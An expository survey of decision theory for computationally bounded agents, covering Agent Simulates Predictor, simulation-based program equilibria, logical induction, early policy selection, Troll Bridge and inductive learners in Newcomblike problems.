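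The assumption also determines what their model implies for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent and then fills the second box if that makes the forecast correct. The agent is now the player who commits, and committing to one box earns it the million. If the agent simulates the predictor instead, it takes both boxes, because that is the best reply to either forecast, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The agent would have taken both boxes without the information, which is therefore worth nothing to it by the model's own measure. The model reproduces the $1,000 outcome, but it cannot show that extra computing power caused that outcome, because its players use the dominance argument from the start.

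*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes simulations that reveal a robot's actual move from those that reveal only the probabilities with which it chooses. Against a robot that chooses completely at random, a simulator that learns the actual move can win every time, while one that learns only the probabilities gains no such advantage. In Drescher's problem, the agent can be sure of the forecast only if the predictor is deterministic or the agent can copy the predictor's random numbers.

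Some programs cooperate by using simulation instead of proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain. With ε at 5%, the chain has 20 levels on average. The last level always cooperates and each earlier level copies the one after it, so both programs cooperate.

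The random first move leaves the program slightly open to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a program that always defects gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest. That averages 1.1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. But the method requires each program to be able to run the other. Drescher's predictor cannot run the agent, so it would need a way to predict the agent's choice with less computation.

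A predictor with very little computing power might look only at the text of the agent's code. On AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan described a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubted that this really makes sense, and a program could easily include the string and still defect. But he thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that cannot do much computation on its opponent.

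### Is the problem fair?

Slepnev's agent can be excused for losing if the problem penalises its reasoning rather than its choice. A fair problem gives the same result to any two agents that take the same action, and Agent Simulates Predictor does not. Suppose two programs both take one box, but the first does so in two lines of code and the second only after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The cautious predictor can prove that the first program takes one box, so it fills the box and the program gets $1,000,000. It can't prove this about the second program, so it leaves the box empty and the program gets $0.

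Leong raised this point as a question about consistency. Defenders of one-boxing call Newcomb's problem fair in this sense, unlike a problem that rewards only agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order. Agent Simulates Predictor seems unfair by the same standard, because the predictor may make a mistake if the agent's algorithm is too complex.

Slepnev agreed. He had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems: his game trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. None of them covers ordinary programs with limited time, and he had not found one that does, though he left open whether somebody else might. One reader of his 2011 post had gone further and called the problem ill-posed. In that reader's framework, the world may respond only to an agent's strategy, meaning what the agent does after each observation. A predictor that examines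 the decision theory behind the strategy breaks this rule.

Others thought the problem was at least more reasonable than the alphabetical one. An agent that maximises utility can't win the alphabetical problem without ceasing to maximise utility, but it might still win this one if it found a proof of at most N symbols that taking one box is best. The predictor would find that proof too and fill the box. One reader of the 2011 post sketched how Löb's theorem might produce such a proof, but did not work out the details.

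The respondent who described the bargaining game judged fairness differently, counting a problem as fair if it captures something about a real one. Newcomb's problem distils the prisoner's dilemma, and Agent Simulates Predictor distils bargaining between parties of unequal ability. People do negotiate with others who can't follow their reasoning in detail but know what kind of person they are dealing with. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't answer Leong, who had set aside whether the problem is worth considering and asked whether an ideal agent should be expected to get the best result.

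Another respondent defended the problem on Leong's terms by changing how the predictor learns about the agent. In this version, the agent and the predictor face a long series of such problems, and both know what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor can therefore learn from the agent's record instead of analysing its code. Two programs that always take one box have the same record, so the predictor eventually treats them alike, however long their calculations are.

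## Beliefs that improve with time: logical induction and early choice of policy

A predictor that learns from an agent's record can predict the agent without proving anything about its code. Logical induction takes a similar approach to mathematics as a whole. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, using both new proofs and patterns in how earlier statements turned out. A logical inductor always gives a probability, whereas an agent that searches for proofs has no guidance until it finds one. Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed the method in *Logical Induction*.

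### A market in mathematical statements

The method treats probabilities as prices. As in de Finetti's argument, a ticket on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Pₙ(S) is the price on day n of a ticket on S. A slow process outputs theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that looks for mispriced tickets. It produces a trading strategy for each day and must do so in polynomial time, for instance in n² or n³ steps on day n. The strategy sets how many tickets to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far. Continuity is required because of sentences such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A ticket on this sentence is a bargain at 49 cents, because the sentence is then true, but worthless at 50 cents, because it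 is then false. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. If its orders change continuously, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

Because many tickets never pay out, the definition values a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" to statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far, judged only by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all such assignments, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

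Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one ticket a day never has more than $5 at risk. From day 10 on, every ticket is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without end. Traders can also gain from statements that nobody ever proves. If "S or R" is a theorem, ten tickets on S at 20 cents and ten on R at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

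This standard is weaker than de Finetti's. A bookmaker who has computed one digit of pi can still take money from a logical inductor, but no efficient program can make unlimited profit from one while risking only a limited amount.

### What the prices come to reflect

Most of the results in *Logical Induction* are proved by showing that if the prices failed to reflect some pattern, a trader could use it to make money forever.

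For example, take a sequence of positions in the digits of pi that grows so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time, and let Sₙ state that the digit at the nth position is a 7. If no efficient method picks out cases in which a 7 is more or less likely than usual, Pₙ(Sₙ) approaches 10%. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a ticket each time and keep 5 cents on average. MacFie's forecasts required somebody to choose a class of similar questions, but here the prices have to do well on every sequence that an efficient program can list.

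Prices can also become accurate before a proof is available. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. Running the program on an input proves the claim for that input, but the runs take longer and longer as the inputs grow. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, however long after day n the run finishes. The day-n prices of the three separate outputs approach a total of $1, even if nobody can yet tell which output is correct.

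An agent needs expected values as well as probabilities. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × Σ Pₙ(X > i/n),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. Conditional probabilities follow the usual formula, with a cap at 1 because early prices may not add up. Conditioning on R produces a logical inductor for the theory that has R as an extra axiom.

An agent that decides by these prices is a program that contains the market, so it also has to form beliefs about itself. Prices for statements about the market's own current prices become accurate, and the price of the self-referential sentence above approaches 50 cents. The expected value that the agent assigns to a quantity today also approaches the one it expects to assign on a later day, so it doesn't expect to change its mind in a particular direction.

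These results describe what happens as n grows, but they don't give a day by which the prices are good. If somebody set every price to zero on day 23, the sequence would still count as a logical inductor. So the person with the $2 ticket can't use a theorem of this kind to show that today's price for the 87,653rd digit is sensible.

### What it costs to run

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues give for computing the prices works as follows.

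1. On day n, take the first n traders from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader.
2. Make versions of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale back any trade that could exceed the budget.
3. Combine all of these into one large trader, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b).
4. Find prices at which the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars under any assignment of "true" and "false".

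The large trader's total gain then stays below $1 forever. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large one could too, so no single trader can exploit it.

A theorem about continuous functions guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the algorithm finds them by trying one list of prices after another. If the large trader deals in only ten sentences on day 20, and their prices must be accurate to one part in 2^20 (about a millionth), there are 2^200 (about 10^60) possible lists, and testing each one can involve 1,024 truth assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

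The algorithm also cannot focus its computation on the statements that matter for a decision. Its computation goes to whatever the traders trade, so it cannot determine whether a digit is worth computing, which was Savage's question.

### Choosing by conditional expectation

The obvious way to act on these beliefs, taking the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, can fail even in the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, an agent that chooses this way takes the $5 bill every day.

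The cause is a trader that starts with most of the money and bets that the utility will be 0 if the agent takes the $10 bill. To bet on S conditional on R, a trader buys one ticket on "R and S" and sells p tickets on R, where p is the conditional price. If R is false, all of these tickets are worthless and the bet is void. The rich trader's bets make the $10 bill look bad, and no other trader has enough money to correct the price, so the agent takes the $5 bill. The bets about the $10 bill are then void, and the trader's bets about the $5 bill are accurate, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

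One reader pointed out that agents based on provability logic or halting oracles don't have this difficulty. The reply was that a stricter inductor would also handle the two bills, if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and its probabilities were always consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". But inductors are meant for payoffs that the agent cannot prove and has to infer from experience. Another reader suggested funding traders that bet on every action having at least a small chance. That would not hurt the rich trader, whose bets stay void unless the agent takes the $10 bill now and then.

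The agent can do so by exploring, which means occasionally taking a different action at random. If it explores on 1% of days, the rich trader loses money on those days, and the agent learns to take the $10 bill on the rest. But even rare exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions if one of its options is very harmful.

Garrabrant thinks another problem with exploration is more serious. An action taken to explore may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, because other parties can foresee only one of them. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability its own inductor assigns that day to its taking the $5 bill. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent.

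| Usual choice (99% of days) | Average from the bills | Average from the forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 bill | $5.05 | $99 | $104.05 |
| $10 bill | $9.95 | $1 | $10.95 |

The inductor cannot predict which days the agent will explore, so the forecast is the same on those days as on any other. An agent that usually takes the $5 bill earns $5 more whenever it explores, so it switches to the $10 bill, and its average payoff falls from about $104 to about $11. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

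### A guess and a coin

Exploration supplies data about every action, but the data don't determine which other facts would stay the same if the action changed. This problem can arise without a predictor. Suppose an agent guesses how a coin has landed. Let A be the guess and C the coin, each either 0 or 1. Let X = A XOR C, which is 0 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. Over many rounds, the results are as follows.

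| Guess A | Coin C | Result X | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (right) | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (right) | 5% |

A guess of 0 is right 90% of the time and a guess of 1 only 10% of the time, so an agent that chooses by conditional expectation guesses 0.

This is good advice if the coin is biased and the agent has been guessing at random. Changing the guess from 1 to 0 then has no effect on the coin and raises the chance of being right from 10% to 90%. But a different process produces the same table. First, a separate fair coin toss determines whether the agent will be right. The agent then guesses 0 in 90% of the rounds in which it will be right, and 1 in 90% of the rounds in which it will be wrong. Finally, somebody places the coin to make the guess right or wrong, as the toss determined. Here, changing the guess only changes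 how the coin is placed, and the agent is right half the time whatever it guesses.

With a real coin, an observer could tell which process is at work from the order of events. If A, C and X are the outputs of three programs, they have no order in time, and we can just as well write the equation as C = A XOR X. A logical inductor can supply the whole table, because its entries are prices for combined statements. The modeller still has to decide whether to hold C or X fixed to get a logical counterfactual from the table.

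### Facts the agent has already computed

Garrabrant's other obstacle resembles counterfactual mugging. The agent knows a random bit, 0 or 1, that a much more powerful predictor does not know. The agent again chooses between the two bills. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects the agent would take the $5 bill if the bit were 0. With a reward of $100, the policies compare as follows:

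| Policy | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that chooses after learning the bit always takes the $10 bill, because no reward is available if the bit is 0, and if the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would do on 0, which this choice does not affect. The predictor in this example can foresee when the agent will explore, so unpredictable exploration does not cause the agent's loss.

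Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People who have nothing to hide may still decline to answer a question, even though this hurts them socially, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have something to hide. Poker players rely on the same reasoning. An agent that doesn't yet know the bit would want to commit to the third policy, and therefore to replace its own decision theory.

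An updateless agent would return to its prior and choose the policy with the highest average payoff under it. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its traders gain and lose wealth over time, so its beliefs on day 1,000 differ from its day 1 beliefs by more than a list of observations. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine logical induction with updatelessness.

### Choosing the policy early

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposed using the inductor's beliefs from an early day in place of a prior. To act on day n, the agent uses the prices of a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy, which is a program that receives the prices of day n and returns an action. The agent then runs the policy on the later and better prices of day n.

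If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, the beliefs of day 20 choose the policy for a day around one million. Write m for f(n). The agent picks the policy p with the highest value of

Eₘ(U(x), given that f(x) = m and the agent's policy on day x is p).

The formula uses x instead of n because the early market may not yet trade in statements about a number as large as n. The early beliefs therefore have to be about how well policies do on an unspecified later day, and the policy can use the actual n when it runs. Demski also assumes a stronger inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit, so that its early prices cover statements long enough to describe such days.

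An agent that chooses its policy early can still benefit from all its later thinking, because one available policy is "take the action with the highest expected utility according to the prices of day n". The agent only has to use its early beliefs to recognise the problems in which a different policy does better. The set of policies must grow slowly, or the agent will tend to pick whichever policy its rough estimates overrate the most. With slower growth, a trader can spot the overrating and make money by betting against the top-rated policies.

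The proposal resembles Wei Dai's UDT2 and Slepnev's UDT1.5, in which the agent also chooses a program to run. Paul Christiano asked what the proposal added to UDT2, and Demski answered that it has a precise definition and that f determines how updateless the agent is.

### The early policy at work

In Newcomb's problem, policy selection changes what the agent learns by exploring. The agent sometimes picks a policy at random, and only its early beliefs are too weak to predict when. A predictor with the beliefs of day n can predict this, so it forecasts explored policies correctly too. The million is therefore there whenever the agent tries the policy of taking one box, and missing whenever it tries taking both. The early beliefs come to assign a value of $1,000,000 to taking one box and $1,000 to taking both, so the agent takes one box.

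In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent pays if the digit is too hard for the early market to predict. The early prices then give odd and even a probability of 50% each, which favours a policy of paying, and the agent keeps to that policy even if later prices show that the digit is odd.

Agent Simulates Predictor requires three dates. Suppose the agent chooses its policy with its beliefs from day 20, the predictor uses its beliefs from day 1,000, and the agent acts on day 1,000,000. By then, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did. But the predictor can also compute which policy the agent chose on day 20 and respond to it. On day 20 the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, so it can treat the prediction as connected to its policy, and it picks a policy that predictably takes one box.

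The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent does best by one-boxing with a probability just above that, which yields almost $1,000,050 on average. If it instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent should always one-box.

Demski also considers a letter from an honest blackmailer who predicts the agent reliably. The blackmailer sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck the agent, or the agent will pay up on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and costs $1,000,000, and the letter demands $1,000. An agent that waits for the letter and then uses conditional expectation will pay because, given the letter, paying indicates that no disaster has struck and refusing indicates that one has. If the blackmailer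 tries once a year, a policy of paying costs $990 a year on average and does nothing to prevent disasters. An agent that chooses its policy using its early beliefs will refuse, because those beliefs assign the disaster the same 1% chance under both policies.

### Too early and too late

All of these answers depend on f. Suppose the digit in the mugging is odd and the inductor works this out by day 200. The table compares three ways of choosing the stage.

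| f(n) | Stage used for day 1,000,000 | Response to the mugging | First day that uses the beliefs of day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | About day 20 | Pays, if the early prices are sensible | About 10^30 |
| √n | Day 1,000 | Refuses | 10,000 |
| n/2 | Day 500,000 | Refuses | 200 |

With the square root, the agent chooses its policy after the market has learned that the digit is odd, so paying looks like a plain loss of $100. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that chooses its policy on day 5,000 already knows a forecast from day 1,000, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000, like Slepnev's proof-searching agent.

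With the logarithm, the agent avoids this but has to rely on very immature prices. The definition of a logical inductor allows a price of half a percent for "the digit is even" on day 20. Paying is worthwhile only above about 1%, so an agent using that price would refuse. The agent would also have to wait until about day 10^30 to choose policies with the beliefs of day 100.

Demski regards this as a real trade-off, not a technical flaw. To pay when the digit is easier to compute, an agent has to choose its policy using beliefs that take stranger possibilities seriously. He complains that his own proposal gives no guidance on f. He calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", although he knew of no other that solved as many problems at once.

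Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging. He also doesn't think facts divide neatly into those an agent should use and those it should ignore. That is why the agent chooses a whole policy for responding to what it learns.

Even the earliest stage may be too late to choose a policy before some facts are known. In another of his examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it plants the flowers. But the modeller may have given the inductor axioms about the agent, or data from the agent's senses, that immediately imply the agent exists.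 The agent would then be sure of its existence from the first stage.

### The troll under the bridge

Demski concedes that policy selection probably fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, whichever f the modeller chooses. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should clearly cross whenever it isn't exploring. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". For sufficiently large n, the argument runs as follows.

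1. Suppose that the inductor has a proof of T by the early stage.
2. The best policy is then to stay, because 5 is more than 0.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
4. So if T has a proof by that stage, T is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, T itself is provable. The early beliefs come to include it, and the agent stops crossing except when it explores.

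The bridge blows up on the days when the agent explores, which seems to confirm T. A smaller f only postpones the failure, because the early stage must keep advancing and will eventually reach the proof. In the mugging, however, a slower f lets the agent handle more cases.

Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Christiano doubted it and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial money bets in favour of crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, at least in an inductor that moves the price of a proved statement straight to $1. He agreed that the case needed more careful work.

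Policy selection also leaves open how an agent could think longer about which policy to use. In a series of connected decisions, the agent could fix one policy at the start, and this policy would probably not replace itself with another that runs about as fast. But the agent would then be stuck with a policy chosen using its early beliefs. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski says he would prefer an agent that keeps improving its policy without wanting to undo its earlier choices, and he doubts that this approach can provide one.

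With several agents, the outcome may change if each uses a different f. Demski thought that policy selection might lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent could cooperate with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other cooperating, so two such agents would raise each other's probability of cooperating. He noted that this is not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by cooperating slightly less. By June 2019, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he had concluded that updateless decision theory lacks the concepts needed for coordination between agents, and he linked this to its difficulties with logical uncertainty.

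### Who chooses the stage?

Several years after Demski's original post, Richard Ngo suggested letting the inductor help choose the stage. Beliefs from day f(f(n)) would determine how beliefs from day f(n) are used, and those would determine how beliefs from day n are used. If f is the base-2 logarithm and n is about one million, beliefs from about day 4 would determine how those from day 20 are used.

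Martín Soto, who had studied a similar arrangement with colleagues, agreed that extra levels can help in particular cases by giving the agent more protection against learning a fact too soon. But the first level then has even less knowledge and may make sillier decisions, so the trade-off remains. Soto argued that it has no general solution, because the chaos of early prices and the ignorance that an updateless agent needs both come from not having learned enough. To know in advance which facts to learn first, an agent must either have already thought about them, and so have learned them, or have started with the right prior by luck.

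Demski replied to Ngo that he would prefer to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should disregard. An AI system that chooses its policy too early may give up control to beings that people don't believe exist, while one that chooses too late may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does. Soto likewise thought that researchers would have to look at human priors and the kinds of problems agents really face, since no theorem could pick the right f for every case.

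Two later proposals, open-minded updatelessness and Eventual Learning, also don't specify how much mathematics the agent should know when it chooses its policy. Demski still considered that question unsettled in 2026.

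## Learning from repeated decisions instead of reasoning about one

An agent that chooses its policy early has to predict how well each policy will do. It could instead try different ways of choosing and keep the ones that earn high rewards. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) build a model on this idea in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces a long series of decision problems and judges its options by the rewards they have produced. Unlike a logical inductor, it doesn't need to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

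In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The model doesn't define rewards for the options the agent doesn't take. To see why, suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem and 0 otherwise. A deterministic, logically omniscient agent would know both values in advance. But B would be worth 1 if the agent took A and 0 if it took B, so the option it didn't take would always be worth more. An agent that learns from results only sees 0.5 after taking A and 0 after taking B, so it can settle on A.

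### Promises and tests

A hypothesis in this model is a program that recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for taking it. Whenever the agent chooses an option, it also estimates the reward it will receive. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements.

- **No overestimation.** As the rounds go on, the average of the agent's estimates must not stay above the average of its rewards.
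- **Coverage.** The agent works with a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all tests, of the reward minus the promise. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

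An agent could meet the requirement on estimates by always taking the worst option and correctly predicting its reward. The coverage requirement rules this out, because some hypothesis on the list predicts a higher reward, and following it yields that reward.

Hypotheses need to make promises because the agent may test different hypotheses on different problems. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.1 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number, and a second recommends 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even rounds. If the agent tests the first only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second averages 0.6, so the second looks better. With promises, the first hypothesis promises 0.9 in even rounds, and no test can count against it because the reward always matches the promise. The agent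 therefore has to raise its estimate to 0.9 in those rounds, and it can avoid overestimating only by taking the larger number.

### An auction among the hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues give an algorithm that meets both requirements by holding an auction in every round.

1. Each hypothesis starts with no money and receives a small allowance every round.
2. It bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
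3. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money whenever it wins, until it can no longer outbid the others. The allowance ensures that it always gets another chance to win. In the paper's example, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, once n is larger than i. The payments to all hypotheses total less than 24 over the first million rounds. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so its estimates over those rounds are too high by less than 0.000024 on average.

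The same formula is very slow to fund hypotheses far down the list. Even if number 100 has found a better option, it would need about 10^1,305 rounds to save enough to outbid a rival that reliably earns 0.3. Paying 1/(√n × i²) instead cuts the wait to about 2.3 million rounds, but by then the guaranteed limit on average overestimation has fallen only to about 0.002. Both formulas satisfy the theory, which concerns only long-run behaviour.

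Only finitely many hypotheses take part at any time. If each needs at most about g(t) steps in round t, the auction needs about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as the modeller likes. The extra factor is unavoidable because, if the agent ran within the same limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis. The auction needs little computation compared with the search for prices in logical induction, but it doesn't produce a coherent set of beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger requirement could produce one.

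The auction also credits a hypothesis only with the reward of the round it wins, so a hypothesis gets no credit for a choice that brings reward later. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, compare the auction with older learning systems in which each winning program pays its bid to the previous winner. A program that earns nothing now but leaves the agent in a good position can then recover its bid from the next winner. The paper proposes dividing the situation into several goods, so that no program has to price the whole situation, but leaves open how standard learning problems would fit this form.

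### Betting on one digit after another

Suppose that in round t the agent can take a sure payment or bet on the binary digit of pi at position 2^t. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The digits soon become too distant to compute, and we assume that no efficient method predicts them better than chance.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record never falls, so from some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The agent can't pick out rounds in which the bet does worse than usual, so this hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test, and the estimate must also reach 0.49. The same argument works for every promise below one half.

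In the long run, then, the agent's estimate is at least the larger of the sure payment and one half. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average, which requires betting when the payment is below one half and taking the payment when it is above. If the payments alternate between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent's average reward approaches 0.55, compared with 0.5 for always betting and 0.45 for always taking the payment.

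The model does not determine what the agent does in any particular round, so it gives no odds for Savage's bettor, who bets on a single digit. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that the agent need not bet at even odds "out-of-the-box". They also hold that no theory could give the odds at which people should bet with their colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

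### Playing against a similar agent

The model needs no special rule for other players. Suppose two boundedly rational inductive agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. (Dividing by 3 puts the rewards between 0 and 1.) A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with a single move, whatever the other does. Here it is 1 point, which a player secures by defecting.

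The folk theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues applies to any two-player game with finitely many moves. For any pattern of joint play in which both players average more than their maximin payoffs, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, any two such agents earn at least their maximin payoffs in the long run, provided their lists of hypotheses include the simplest ones.

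We can get cooperation by building the agents so that both cooperate in the same randomly chosen 96% of rounds. In the other 4%, one agent tests a move while the other defects, and each agent tests each of its two moves in 1% of all rounds. Each agent then averages 1.97 points, so neither overestimates if both always estimate 1.8. Suppose a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 2.5 points. The agent tests it only when the other agent is also defecting, so each test earns the agent 1 point and lowers the hypothesis's record by 1.5. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis forever, even though defecting in one of the cooperative rounds would have earned 3 points.

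The construction depends on the two agents sharing random numbers that the hypotheses cannot predict. If a hypothesis could predict which rounds were ordinary, it would make its large promise only in those rounds, and the tests would never count against it.

These agents care only about the current round and cooperate because of what their tests have shown, whereas players in the better-known folk theorems for repeated games cooperate to protect their later rewards. Fictitious play, a standard learning rule in which a player responds to how often the opponent has made each move, always ends in defection here.

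The theorem permits many outcomes besides cooperation. Two agents could defect in 99% of rounds. Or one could defect against a cooperating partner in 45% of rounds and cooperate with it in the rest, which gives the first agent 2.45 points on average and its partner 1.10. The proof constructs agents that reach a chosen outcome, so it doesn't show which outcome two copies of the auction would reach.

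### When rewards depend on the policy

In Newcomb's problem, if the forecast matches the choice in every round, a boundedly rational inductive agent gets the million each time it tests taking one box, so it learns to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which other parties respond to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action, rather than to the action it takes.

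They illustrate this with self-driving cars. If a car drives carefully or aggressively at random each day and other drivers can't tell which, careful driving probably gives better results. But once a type of car is known for driving carefully, other drivers start to cut in front of it. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

The standard model for this kind of learning is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, both can also depend directly on the agent's policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning among several agents, uses the fact that each agent faces an ordinary single-agent environment once the others' policies are specified. This reduction doesn't cover environments that respond directly to the agent's own policy.

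Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action pays and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p finds an average of 10p in it, and taking both boxes always yields 5 more. The policy is worth

10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p,

so the agent should always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of p, the learner finds that both boxes pay more, and it shifts towards taking both. If it converges, it ends up with 5.

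A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose only the actions that look best, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. If the learner doesn't explore forever, a weaker condition applies, which is that the actions it still takes must be equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition because the learner then takes only one action.

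The result is similar to Garrabrant's example of an agent that explores on 1% of days without changing the forecast. A learner could avoid this difficulty by estimating the value of whole policies, but Bell and colleagues think it is unclear how practical that would be.

Many learning theories instead ask an agent to minimise regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best action would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard using another version of Newcomb's problem. Taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box, and taking both pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because both boxes would have paid 1. If it always takes both, it has no regret but earns only 0.25. Minimising regret would therefore make the agent give up two thirds of its reward to lower the payoff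 it is compared with.

### Learners that never settle

If rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may not reach it. Bell and colleagues test this on Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find the traveller. In their asymmetric version, escaping is worth 10, meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0, and meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is also the best policy, with an average payoff of about 6.7.

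The experiments used softmax learners, which choose better-looking actions more often and become less random as a parameter called the temperature falls. The temperature in round n was n^(−α), so it fell faster for larger α. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds. There were 20,000 runs for each value of α in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for each value in steps of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate showed an unexpected kink. A run counted as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more, since always going there yields only 5. The learners reliably succeeded when the temperature fell slowly enough.

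Results were worse in a variant of rock paper scissors where the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Bell and colleagues plotted five runs of a softmax learner and five of a learner that explored 1% of the time, and saw no sign of convergence. The exploring learner kept switching between moves, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner ever converges.

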